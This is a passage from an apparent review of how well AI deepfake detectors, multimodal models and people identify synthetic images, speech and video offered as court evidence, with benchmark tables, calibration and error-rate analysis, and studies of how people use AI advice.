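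An invented example shows why this separation matters. A developer scans 100 restaurant receipts, has an AI system change the total on 50 of them, and saves ten copies of each receipt at different levels of compression. If the developer divides the 1,000 files at random, nearly every receipt will have copies in both the training set and the test set. The software can then score almost perfectly by matching a coffee stain on a test receipt to the same stain on a training receipt labelled "altered", which does not help it assess a receipt from a real case. Keeping all copies of a receipt in the same set prevents this. Keeping all receipts from one restaurant together is safer still, because the software could also associate a restaurant's logo with a label.

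*A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence in the Court System*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, gives a first idea of how detectors cope with court-like material. Its dataset contains 1,505 images, of which 720 are authentic and 785 are altered or invented. The authentic images are surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs from public research collections. The team made most of the fakes by giving commercial image generators from OpenAI, Google and Adobe the sort of request an unskilled person might type. In 349 images, the generator changed the conditions of a scene, such as the weather or the time of day. In 301, it changed one element, for instance by removing a person, switching the colour of a traffic light or adding damage. The other 135 were invented without a source photograph. The team never used a source frame twice, and it took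 the surveillance frames from two collections so that a detector could not treat the look of one collection as a sign of authenticity.

The team then ran four freely available detectors at the thresholds their developers had set. The table includes the AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy in Biswas's tests. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen authentic item.

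| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | AUC | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 47% | 22% | 0.67 | about 2.1 |
| UnivFD | 34% | 17% | 0.64 | about 2.0 |
| DRCT | 24% | 14% | 0.62 | about 1.7 |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.64 | about 1 |

If a photograph is equally likely to be real or fake, a flag from the best of the four tools would raise the chance that it is fake to only about 68%. CNNSpot ranked the images about as well as UnivFD did, but its threshold was useless for this material because it flagged roughly two images in each group. D3's results depended on the type of picture. Its AUC was 0.78 for consumer photographs, 0.69 for surveillance frames and 0.55 for dashcam stills, which is close to guessing. The team had also refined a small group of fakes by hand in Photoshop and ChatGPT. D3 missed the Photoshop edits, giving one of them a score of only 0.04.

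The team did not test commercial tools, so these figures are little guide to how those tools perform. CNNSpot dates from 2020, and the authentic pictures come from research collections, not court files. Grossman's network is also building the free tool for courts mentioned earlier, which will need testing on items that someone outside the network has chosen.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested whether AI-generated documents are harder to detect than AI-generated photographs when everything else is equal. They took 545 photographed documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photographs, and used the same generators to remake each one. Across six detectors, the AUC was on average about 7 percentage points lower for documents than for photographs. When each detector's threshold was set to label 95% of authentic images correctly, the strongest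 detector caught 73% of the remade photographs but 59% of the remade documents.

Part of the explanation is that a page is mostly blank paper, which holds few traces of a generator. Fu and colleagues found that the detectable traces in documents were concentrated in small areas, especially those dense with text, whereas many detectors examine only a section cut from the centre of the image. An examiner who gets a low score on a receipt should therefore check whether the software examined the disputed line. Training detectors on documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) presents a third court-oriented set, SLED-1400, which contains photographs drawn from civil disputes and serves mainly to compare people with AI systems.

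### Standard sets and circulating material

Developers often report near-perfect results on standard research datasets. Nuria Chandra and colleagues assembled a harder test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from material that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that the AUC of leading freely available detectors was 45% to 50% lower on this test than on academic datasets, and that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

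Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, the company that makes the detector they tested. They ran one version of it, dated 15 April 2026, on both kinds of material. The table gives some of their results. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and true frequencies. Sumsub is a large set of swapped faces, and its figures combine original images with compressed, shrunken and digitally enhanced ones.

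| Test set | AUC | Catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage (standard images) | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| Community Forensics (21 generators) | 0.991 | 96% | 0.03 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 0.915 | 58% | 0.07 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | 0.822 | 24% | 0.08 |
| Sumsub, all conditions | 0.872 | 53% | 0.48 |

The results on circulating material are good by the standards of the field. In the original study of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video, while the best free ones had 0.56 and 0.63. But even with an AUC of 0.82, one detector misses about three in four fake videos at a 1% false alarm rate.

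At its default threshold, which is looser than that strict setting, the detector caught 224 of the 385 fake videos (58%) and wrongly flagged 59 of the 429 authentic ones (14%). It was therefore only about four times as likely to flag a fake video as an authentic one. At the strict setting the ratio is about 24, but that estimate rests on about four false alarms, so the ratio could be anything from about 10 to over 90. A lawyer who receives a flag needs to know which threshold produced it, because the developer can truthfully advertise either ratio.

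The averages also hide failures. The detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 for 18 of the 21 generators in the Community Forensics set, but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass, which builds pictures by a less common method. The detector was also weak on small edits. In another set, it caught every image that DALL-E 3 and FLUX generated from scratch, but only 41% to 53% of the images from four programs, most of which fill in part of an existing picture, as a forger would to remove a person from a scene. It still scored those images above authentic ones nearly every time (AUC of about 0.98), so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

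Results also varied with the condition of the file and with whose face was in it. On Sumsub's face swaps, the AUC fell from 0.936 for original images to 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after shrinking. For one face-swapping program, the AUC was 0.989 on a set of celebrity portraits and 0.771 on FairFace, a set that balances racial groups. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the low resolution of the FairFace images partly explains the gap. They may be right, but testers would have to compare groups on images of equal quality to rule out skin tone as a cause.

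BitMind's test software is public and the paper includes unflattering figures, which makes the paper more useful to a court than most marketing. However, the company keeps its model secret and took its rivals' results from other publications. The paper also reports that an independent audit of public tools, including BitMind's, found that they missed many fakes.

### When part of a combined detector fails

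Combining detectors could cover some of these gaps, but it also adds new ways to fail. *Fusion Under Component Failure*, whose merged detector had the high false alarm rate described earlier, also reports what happened when parts of that system stopped working. The system runs three detectors that produce five scores in total, and another trained model merges them into one probability.

The designers tested the system on 14 awkward files. For an image of one pixel, four of the five scores were missing and the remaining score was 0.019, meaning "almost certainly real". The model that merges the scores gave a 0.9985 probability that AI had made the image. Its training data had included no missing scores, and it happened to respond to them by rating an image as near-certain to be fake. When the designers gave it no scores at all, it returned 0.9995.

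Nobody will offer a one-pixel exhibit in court, but the designers met a similar fault in ordinary use. On Apple computers, a software bug disabled the detector that supplies three of the five scores. The system gave no warning and presented the other two detectors' verdict as if all three had contributed. The same document scored 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. In litigation, the two sides could have obtained opposite results from the same file and program.

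The proposed remedy is a quorum rule, under which the system gives no result unless at least two detectors of different design have returned a score. It would have withheld a result for the one-pixel image. Only two detectors worked on a second file, a strip three pixels high. Both scored it as probably real, yet the merged output was 0.9991. Averaging the two scores instead gives 0.25. The rule is simple enough for an examiner to explain to a judge, but the designers have tried it on only these two failures. No detector failed on any of the study's 2,080 ordinary images, so the study cannot show how common such failures are.

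The same study shows that results from a single test set can be misleading. The merged detector was right on 94.7% of 2,000 pictures of faces, but on only half of 80 screenshots. Since 50 of the screenshots were real, labelling every one real would have been right 62.5% of the time. The confidence interval for the detector's AUC on the screenshots runs from 0.27 to 0.55, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The intervals for all five separate scores also include 0.5.

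The paper draws only a limited conclusion from this because the screenshot set is small, someone else labelled it, and neither set contains a controlled sample of images from current generators. The face set also had a flaw. In a sample of 250 faces from each group, every authentic face had one compression setting and every synthetic face had another, so software could have separated the groups by compression alone. The detectors may have done poorly on screenshots because they had relied on this difference, or because they could not handle a new type of picture. Repeating the test with all the faces saved at the same compression setting would help to separate these explanations, but this has not yet been done.

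### A validation record for the parties

A lawyer who receives a tool's result could demand a validation record, a dated document describing how the version used in the case performed in tests. The suggested entries are based on the failures described above.

| Entry | What the record should state |
|---|---|
| Version | Software version, threshold, type of computer, and the dates of the test and of the run in the case |
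| Testers | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether they built the tool |
| Test material | Number, type and sources of authentic and synthetic items, any overlap with the training data, and the compression of each group |
| Generators | Which generators the test covered, and which of them the developer had also used in training |
| Error rates | False alarm and miss rates at the threshold used in the case, with counts and 95% intervals |
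| Conditions | The same rates for compressed, shrunken, cropped, re-recorded and partly edited items |
| Groups | The same rates by language and accent for speech, by skin tone for faces, and by recording device where relevant |
| Known failures | Generators and edits that the tool usually misses, and what it reports when a component fails |
| Retesting | Which changes trigger a new test, and how long the developer keeps old versions |

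In a custody case over a phone recording, the father's lawyer would mostly need the error rates for compressed speech in the language of the recording, and results for faces would be irrelevant. Estimating error rates precisely for a narrow group requires more test items than developers may expect. If a tool raises no false alarms on 30 recordings of speakers with a particular accent, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate on that accent still extends to about 12%. Bringing the upper end down to 1% takes about 370 recordings with no false alarms.

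After each update, the developer should repeat the old test to check whether the update has broken anything, and add a new test with recent generators. On images from recent generators, the AUC of BitMind's detector rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. The later version had trained on other images from the same generators, so this gain is not evidence that the detector works on generators absent from its training data. Miyachi and Uys also ran the April version on fakes from late June and early July, which were too recent to have been in its training data. It detected 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. Retesting on fakes newer than the training data is more useful, but this set contained no authentic items and so cannot give a false alarm rate.

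Updates can also prevent an opponent from checking a result in a case already under way. As BitMind updates its online service, an opponent who submits the same video a year later may be testing different software, and the result may differ for reasons unrelated to the video. A retesting rule should therefore require the developer to keep any version whose result a party has used in court, at least until the time for appeals has passed.

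Official forensic guidance supports parts of this record. NIST, the American standards institute, calls for continuous validation in its description of a Deepfake Challenge Kit for forensic examiners, with periodic reassessment against new threats and a repeat of earlier tests after any software update. The kit is a training package with sample media on which examiners can practise testing a tool, so a lawyer should not accept "tested with the NIST kit" as a certificate. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes best practices for image authentication that cover methods, possible results and their limitations. They are written for laboratory examiners, and a parent who runs a recording through a website has no examiner to apply them.

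WITNESS asks for more than error rates in its TRIED benchmark, a set of criteria for judging detection tools. Anlen and Wojciak (2025) attribute the poor performance of current tools outside the laboratory to problems with explainability, fairness, accessibility and relevance to the context. The proposed record addresses fairness and context by reporting results separately for different groups and conditions, but it doesn't address explainability or accessibility. A tool could have a complete record and still produce a number that no judge can interpret, or cost more than a parent in a custody case can pay.

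In a submission to NIST, WITNESS (2025) complained that current detection metrics concentrate on technical performance and overlook usability. The complaint is fair, and better test items will not fix the problem, because benchmarks measure the software's output and not how a judge will use it. At the strict setting, BitMind's detector would fail to flag about three in four of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. When a fake is not flagged, one judge might ask for the original phone, while another might treat the video as genuine. The detector's error rates would be the same in both cases, but only the first judge would have another chance to discover the forgery.

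## Experiments comparing people and AI on the same images

A judge without an authenticity tool still has the testimony and can look at the picture. To find out whether a tool detects more than an unaided person does, researchers have to test both on the same items. *Can You Trust What You See?*, released in June 2026 by the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal, makes this comparison using the SLED-1400 photographs.

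The Montréal team collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer, insurance and product liability disputes, with 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts. It left out staged pictures and kept ones with bad lighting or motion blur. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators each turned that description into a new picture. The team used all 1,200 synthetic images without picking out the convincing ones.

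The participants were 136 adults without forensic training who knew that some of the images might be AI-generated. Each judged 10 authentic and 10 synthetic images, one at a time and without zooming in. They answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four general multimodal models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) answered the same questions about all 1,400 images.

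### What the participants got wrong

Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of real photographs synthetic (false alarms) and 34.6% of fakes real (misses), so they were only about 1.8 times as likely to answer "synthetic" for a fake as for a real photograph. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because harder pictures took longer. The fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, and the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were right 61% of the time.

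Participants had the most false alarms with receipts and lists, rejecting real ones 51.3% of the time, although they missed fewer fakes in this category (29.1%) than in most others. The 51.3% figure is based on 119 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 60%. Many of those who wrongly rejected a receipt pointed to creases, warped edges or uneven text, which are normal on cheap printed paper carried in a pocket. Damaged electronics had the highest miss rate, 43.1%, but a lower false alarm rate, 31.2%. Nearly all the written reasons were in Chinese, so people used to other kinds of receipt might do better or worse.

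The generator mattered more than the category.

| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by Gemini-3-Flash | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 70.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 28.0% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 35.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 14.0% | 5.9% |

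Participants did slightly better than chance at detecting fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, calling 48.5% of them synthetic compared with 35.8% of real photographs. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to call one of these fakes synthetic as a real photograph. If an image had an even chance of being fake, a "synthetic" verdict would raise that probability to only about 58%. The paper describes the results on Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, but the correct baseline is 35.8%, since a person who is only guessing calls real and fake images synthetic equally often.

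### What the models got wrong

None of the four models called any of the 200 authentic photographs synthetic, but they missed a great many synthetic images. Raw accuracy would be misleading because the participants saw equal numbers of real and synthetic images, whereas six-sevenths of the models' images were synthetic. The table therefore averages each evaluator's accuracy on the two types.

| Evaluator | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average accuracy on real and synthetic | AUC |
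|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 35.8% | 64.8% | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.8% | 0 in 200 | 78.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.8% | 0 in 200 | 76.9% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 0 in 200 | 66.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.2% | 0 in 200 | 66.1% | 0.75 |

On this average, every model did at least slightly better than the participants, although GPT-5.1's raw accuracy was only 41.9%. A court would still have little use for a model that fails on the most convincing fakes. Gemini-3-Pro detected 7% of the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and GPT-5.1 detected 1.5%. If a forger might have used that generator and a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, an answer of "real" from an average model lowers that chance only to about 48%.

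As with the commercial detector in Ali's test, the absence of false alarms does not make a flag conclusive. If a model's true false alarm rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none in 200 photographs would be 0.985^200, or about 5%, so a rate of around 1.5% is still plausible. (Ali's limit of 1.83% for the same count comes from a stricter, two-sided interval.) Pooling the four models' 800 correct answers does not tighten the limit much, because they all judged the same 200 photographs. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, GPT-5.1 would be no more likely to flag a Gemini-3-Pro-Image fake than a real photograph. The authentic pictures also came from public datasets and web searches, so the models may have seen some of them in training, unlike a photograph from a party's phone.

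Three specialised detectors did worse than the general models. They flagged at most 2.5% of real photographs, but UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes, CNNDetect caught 1.2%, and the third caught 9.2%. The team labelled an image synthetic when a detector's score passed 0.5. A lower cut-off might have improved UnivFD's result somewhat, since it caught 34% of the court-like fakes in the test by McConvey and colleagues, who used its developers' threshold. All three detectors are free research programs, so these results provide little evidence about commercial ones.

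### Confidence

To compare confidence with accuracy, the team converted the seven-point scale into a probability of being right, from 50% for an answer of 1 to 100% for an answer of 7. The participants' average rating of 5.18 converts to about 85%, but they were right about 65% of the time. The calibration error was 0.20 for people and 0.32 to 0.54 for the models. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7, but they were still wrong nearly one time in five when they claimed complete certainty.

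The models rated their confidence at 6 or 7 for nearly every answer, and higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 but only 29% at level 7. It gave the top rating 776 times, so it must have called about 550 fakes real with complete certainty. People answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, while three of the models never did and GPT-5.1 did so for 9 of its 1,400 images.

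Part of this gap comes from the design, however. A model that very confidently labels fakes as real looks worse the more fakes there are in the collection, and the models were shown far more fakes than the participants were. The published errors imply that the models' stated confidence averaged about 96%. If it stayed that high on a collection that was half authentic, the gap would shrink to roughly 0.17 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.30 for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL. On that rough estimate, Gemini-3-Flash would be about as well calibrated as the participants, and the other two would still be worse.

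The models' confidence ratings also carried information that their labels of "real" or "synthetic" did not. The team put each answer on a single scale, from "synthetic, 7" to "real, 7", and checked how often a fake came closer to the synthetic end than an authentic picture did. This gives the AUC figures above, on which three of the four models beat people. When GPT-5.1 answered "real, 5", the picture was often fake, though a lawyer would naturally read that answer as mild reassurance. A developer could flag every picture that does not get a firm "real". That would catch more fakes but raise more false alarms, and someone would have to measure both on new images before a court relied on the new threshold.

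### Would a person and a model do better together?

People and models often misjudged different images. One synthetic image showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models classified it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7. Gemini-3-Flash was most accurate on receipts (90%), the category where people were least accurate.

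The team measured this with a correlation, which is 0 when two evaluators' successes are unrelated and 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, even though the models came from three companies. Of the synthetic images, 38.8% were missed by all four models. A lawyer who asks a second chatbot about a picture that the first has called real will therefore probably learn little from the answer.

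The paper overstates how far the models share their mistakes. It calculates that four independent models would all miss the same fake only 9.9% of the time, but this treats all fakes as equally hard. Nearly any model will catch a Qwen image but miss one from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so models would often miss the same fakes even if their errors were otherwise unrelated. Using each model's catch rate for each generator, four independent models would all miss about 29% of the fakes. The observed 38.8% is about a third higher than this estimate, but about four times the paper's.

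The low correlation between people and models is also less certain than it looks, because participants gave only 1,308 definite answers about the synthetic images, or about one per image. One person's answer is a noisy measure of how hard an image is for people in general, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. Two groups of participants might also have agreed with each other only modestly. Testing this would require many more answers about each image.

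The people and most of the models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images. On another 18.8% only the people were right, and on 10.4% only the models were. Someone who always knew which side to believe could therefore get about 85% of the images right. The paper concludes that combining the two is better than using either alone, but nobody in a courtroom knows which side to believe, so courts need a rule for disagreements, and the obvious rules give disappointing results.

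The next table shows estimates of how one participant and Gemini-3-Flash would perform together. The estimates use the published rates for each generator and assume that, among images from the same generator, the person's errors are independent of the model's.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average accuracy on real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% | 36% | 65% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 58% | 0% | 79% |
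| Synthetic if either says so | 80% | 36% | 72% |
| Synthetic only if both say so | 43% | 0% | 72% |

Both combinations have a lower average accuracy than the model alone. The first keeps all of the person's false alarms, and the second discards fakes that the model caught. The "either" rule could still suit a clerk who responds to a flag only by asking for the original file, because it misses 20% of the fakes, compared with 42% for the model alone. It would be a bad rule for deciding whom to believe. A better rule might rely on the person only when they are confident, but the study did not test any such rule.

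The participants also did not see a model's answers, so the study shows that there is room for improvement but not whether people given a tool's result would use it to correct their own mistakes or would copy the tool's mistakes. The study provides little direct evidence about judges, because the participants had no case file, testimony or original device. They also knew that some images were fake, whereas in most disputes one party only alleges that the evidence is fake.

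### Voices, faces and video

The closest comparison for a case about a phone recording is an experiment on speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people and a detector judged the same English clips. The fakes came from 138 speech-generation and voice-conversion systems. People were right 68.7% of the time and the detector 94.5%. People called genuine speech fake 35.9% of the time, almost the same false alarm rate as for the Montréal photographs.

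In a similar game four years earlier, the false alarm rate was 27.3%, and people caught about the same share of fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of real recordings. Such suspicion could hurt a parent with a genuine recording of threats, but the two games used different real speech, and harder clips may explain some of the increase in false alarms. The players were also volunteers who, unlike judges, learned the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. The researchers used their own detector, trained partly on public data. It did worst on two newer families of speech generator, but its accuracy of about 84% on each was still well above the listeners'.

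With faces and video, whether people or AI do better depends on the dataset. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 American students real faces and faces made with StyleGAN2, an older generator. The students averaged 49% accuracy and a detector 97%. The detector appears to be the same 2020 program that caught 1.2% of the fakes in SLED-1400, so its success depended on getting the sort of image it was built for. In a second experiment, 1,901 students watched ten-second clips, half of them altered, mostly by face-swapping. The students were right 63% of the time and the best detector 49%, partly because it called 86% of the real videos fake.

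Other video studies also disagree about whether people or detectors do better. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites earlier work on one set of fake celebrity clips in which detectors were right 87.5% to 97.5% of the time and people 63.3%. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), which used five-second synthetic videos, people had an average AUC of 0.93, against 0.69 for one of the detectors. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that several studies have found that people and detectors make different errors, which suggests that the Montréal result is not limited to photographs of damaged goods. Since software does better than people on some video tests and worse on others, a court needs to know whether the tool has done well on the kind of video in dispute.

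### People with professional training

Radiologists are a useful test of expert judgment because they look at X-rays all day, and an injury claim can depend on an X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined real and AI-generated X-rays. Before they were told the study's purpose, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Once they knew, they correctly told real images from fake ones 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92% on the images made with ChatGPT. Years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. The 41% figure is perhaps the most relevant to courts, because experiments that warn participants about fakes cannot show how often an unprompted person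 would think of one.

Four multimodal models judged the same X-rays. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%, but Llama 4 Maverick only 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o had produced the fakes itself, and its accuracy fell to 75.5% on X-rays from a different generator. Depending on the chatbot, a user could have got answers more accurate than an average radiologist's or only a little better than chance.

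Another radiology study, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, found that readers were more cautious about calling an image fake. They caught 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and rejected 7.6% of the real ones. Specialists who err this way would add less to a model than the Montréal participants might, because they, like the model, mostly err by accepting fakes.

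Training may make people less likely to mistake real images for fakes, at least in the short term. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on typical AI errors such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and then judged another 40. Half saw one set first and half saw the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. In earlier studies, by contrast, training often led people to catch more fakes but also to reject more real images.

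The result is encouraging for the receipt problem, but the estimated gain on real images is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 27.7 points. The second test also came straight after the session, and the images dated from a time when AI generators often produced malformed hands. None of these experiments gave forensic examiners what they would normally ask for: the original file, its metadata and time to compare it with other files from the same device. The experiments measure how well professionals judge by eye, which is only part of an examiner's work.

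### Newer models and edited photographs

The Montréal team tested models from late 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, included the slightly newer GPT-5.2 in a test on portraits. Given one real and one fake face together, it correctly told them apart 82.5% of the time on average, and up to 97.9% for some generators. This is easier than a court's task, because the model only had to choose between two images, exactly one of which was fake. A judge seldom has a genuine counterpart to compare with the disputed image. Salamon and colleagues also found that Gemini was about 10% less accurate on images carrying Google's invisible watermark than on images without it, which suggests that asking a chatbot about an image can't replace running the program that reads the watermark.

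Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the newest general model in these comparisons. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), it was the most accurate general model tested on videos of disasters and similar events, with an average accuracy of about 63% on real and fake clips. Its accuracy ranged from 54% to 75% depending on how the fakes were made. Three differently worded prompts gave nearly the same overall accuracy, so better wording is unlikely to improve it much.

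Image generators have also changed. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors perform worse on pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, both newer than anything in SLED-1400. Catch rates may therefore now be higher than those measured in Montréal because the models are better, or lower because the fakes are harder to detect, and only a new test can show which change has been larger.

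SLED-1400 also leaves out edited photographs. Its fakes are new pictures generated from written descriptions, whereas a party who wants a higher payout might add a dent to a real photograph of a car. For *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make this kind of change to real photographs and kept the successful edits. Human annotators labelled these real 44.9% of the time and manipulated 46.1%, and gave much the same answers for untouched photographs, so they could barely tell the two apart. With a photograph like this, a judge would learn more by asking for the original file than by looking at the image for longer.

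## Experiments on how results and reasons are shown to people

The Montréal study left open what people do with a tool's result once they have it. An early experiment on this question, using videos, appears in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports two online studies with 15,016 participants in total. In one of them, people could change their answer after seeing a detector's prediction.

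### Advice after a first answer

Participants watched one video at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was a deepfake. They then saw the detector's percentage and could move the slider again. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that the scale ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%. Half of the 54 videos were deepfakes. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports 304 paid participants who judged twenty videos each, while *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports 9,492 people in this part of the experiment, so they probably describe different groups.

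According to *Diverse Misinformation*, people were right 66% of the time alone and 73% of the time after seeing the detector's prediction, while the detector was right 65% of the time. Groh and colleagues concluded that people with the prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone, but the 65% is an estimate from a separate set of test videos. On the videos in the experiment, the detector was right 78% of the time, according to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). By that figure, an average participant would have done better to copy the detector every time.

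Groh and colleagues also found that a detector's wrong predictions often made people less accurate. All their participants knew they were looking for deepfakes. This matters because people in the survey for *Diverse Misinformation*, who did not know to look for them, were right only 51% of the time. *Diverse Misinformation* recommended testing how unwarned people perform with a detector's help, which would be closer to the position of a judge who receives a flag on an exhibit that nobody has challenged.

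### When people change their minds

Berger and colleagues measured how often people take good and bad advice. The ten datasets they combined, including the one on deepfake videos, contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The other tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting invented hotel reviews and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Some participants were doctors, most were lay people, and none took part as judges.

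The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People were only about 1.7 times as likely to accept correct advice as incorrect advice. In most disagreements, people did not switch to the AI's answer, which may surprise anyone worried about automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it).

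However, these people had already committed to an answer. A judge who reads "86% fake" in a report before playing the recording has no earlier answer to defend. One of the ten studies, on repeat arrests, compared people who saw the prediction first with people who saw it second, but Berger and colleagues used only the data from the second group. Their results therefore give no reason to think that judges who see the score first would also resist it. Berger and colleagues also note that researchers have documented automation bias in many other fields.

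Berger and colleagues give a formula for how accurate a person will be with advice. Let H be the person's accuracy alone and T the tool's accuracy. R is the share of people who switch when the tool disagrees and is right, and W is the share who switch when it disagrees and is wrong. If the person's errors and the tool's errors are independent:

accuracy with advice = H × T + H × (1 − T) × (1 − W) + (1 − H) × T × R

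The first term covers cases in which the person and the advice are both right. The second covers cases in which the person is right and keeps their answer despite wrong advice, and the third covers cases in which the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. With H = 66%, T = 78%, R = 34% and W = 20%, the formula gives 72%, close to the 73% in the deepfake experiment.

The next table applies the formula to tools of different quality. Its last column shows an alternative that Berger and colleagues favour. In this alternative, a person and the tool judge the item separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the tool's answer decides.

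| Tool's accuracy | Person alone | Person who sees the tool's answer | Person who copies the tool | Second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 66% | 65% | 50% | 66% |
| 30% | 66% | 60% | 30% | 57% |

People who are reluctant to switch to the tool's answer lose much of the benefit of a good tool, but they are also misled less often by a bad one. An accuracy of 30% is plausible if the disputed items are fakes from a generator that the tool usually misses. The calculation assumes that people switch equally often whatever the tool's quality, which may not hold if they know how the tool performed in tests.

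The tie-breaking method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate. It also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A judge who sits alone has nobody to break the tie, and a court could hardly accept a finding just because one judge and one program agreed. A forensic laboratory could use the method more easily. One examiner would write down a conclusion before opening the tool's result, and if the two disagreed, a colleague who knew neither answer would examine the item.

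### Verdicts and percentages

In these ten datasets, some studies presented the advice as a choice alone, some as a choice with a confidence level, and some as a probability. Berger and colleagues pooled the datasets without comparing the formats, so their results cannot show which format a court should prefer.

A bare verdict ("synthetic") is quick to read, but it shows only which side of the threshold the score fell on, so readers can't tell how far the result should change their opinion. For BitMind's detector on circulating videos, "synthetic" could correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 4 or about 24, depending on the threshold.

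A percentage shows more of the tool's output, but readers can easily mistake it for the chance that the item is fake. This mistake would have done little harm in the deepfake experiment if the detector was well calibrated for that set of videos, half of which were fake. But if only 1 in 100 disputed recordings is fake, a recording that scores 86% on a tool calibrated on a half-fake set has only about a 6% chance of being fake. An experiment with equal numbers of real and fake items can't reveal the mistake if the tool is calibrated for that mix, because the score then matches the actual chance.

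### Likelihood ratios and verbal scales

A likelihood ratio does not include a base rate, but readers can add one without noticing. Someone who remembers the hypothetical tool's ratio of 45 as "the recording is 45 times more likely to be synthetic" is assuming a 98% probability that the recording is synthetic, which is correct only if it was equally likely to be synthetic or genuine before the tool ran.

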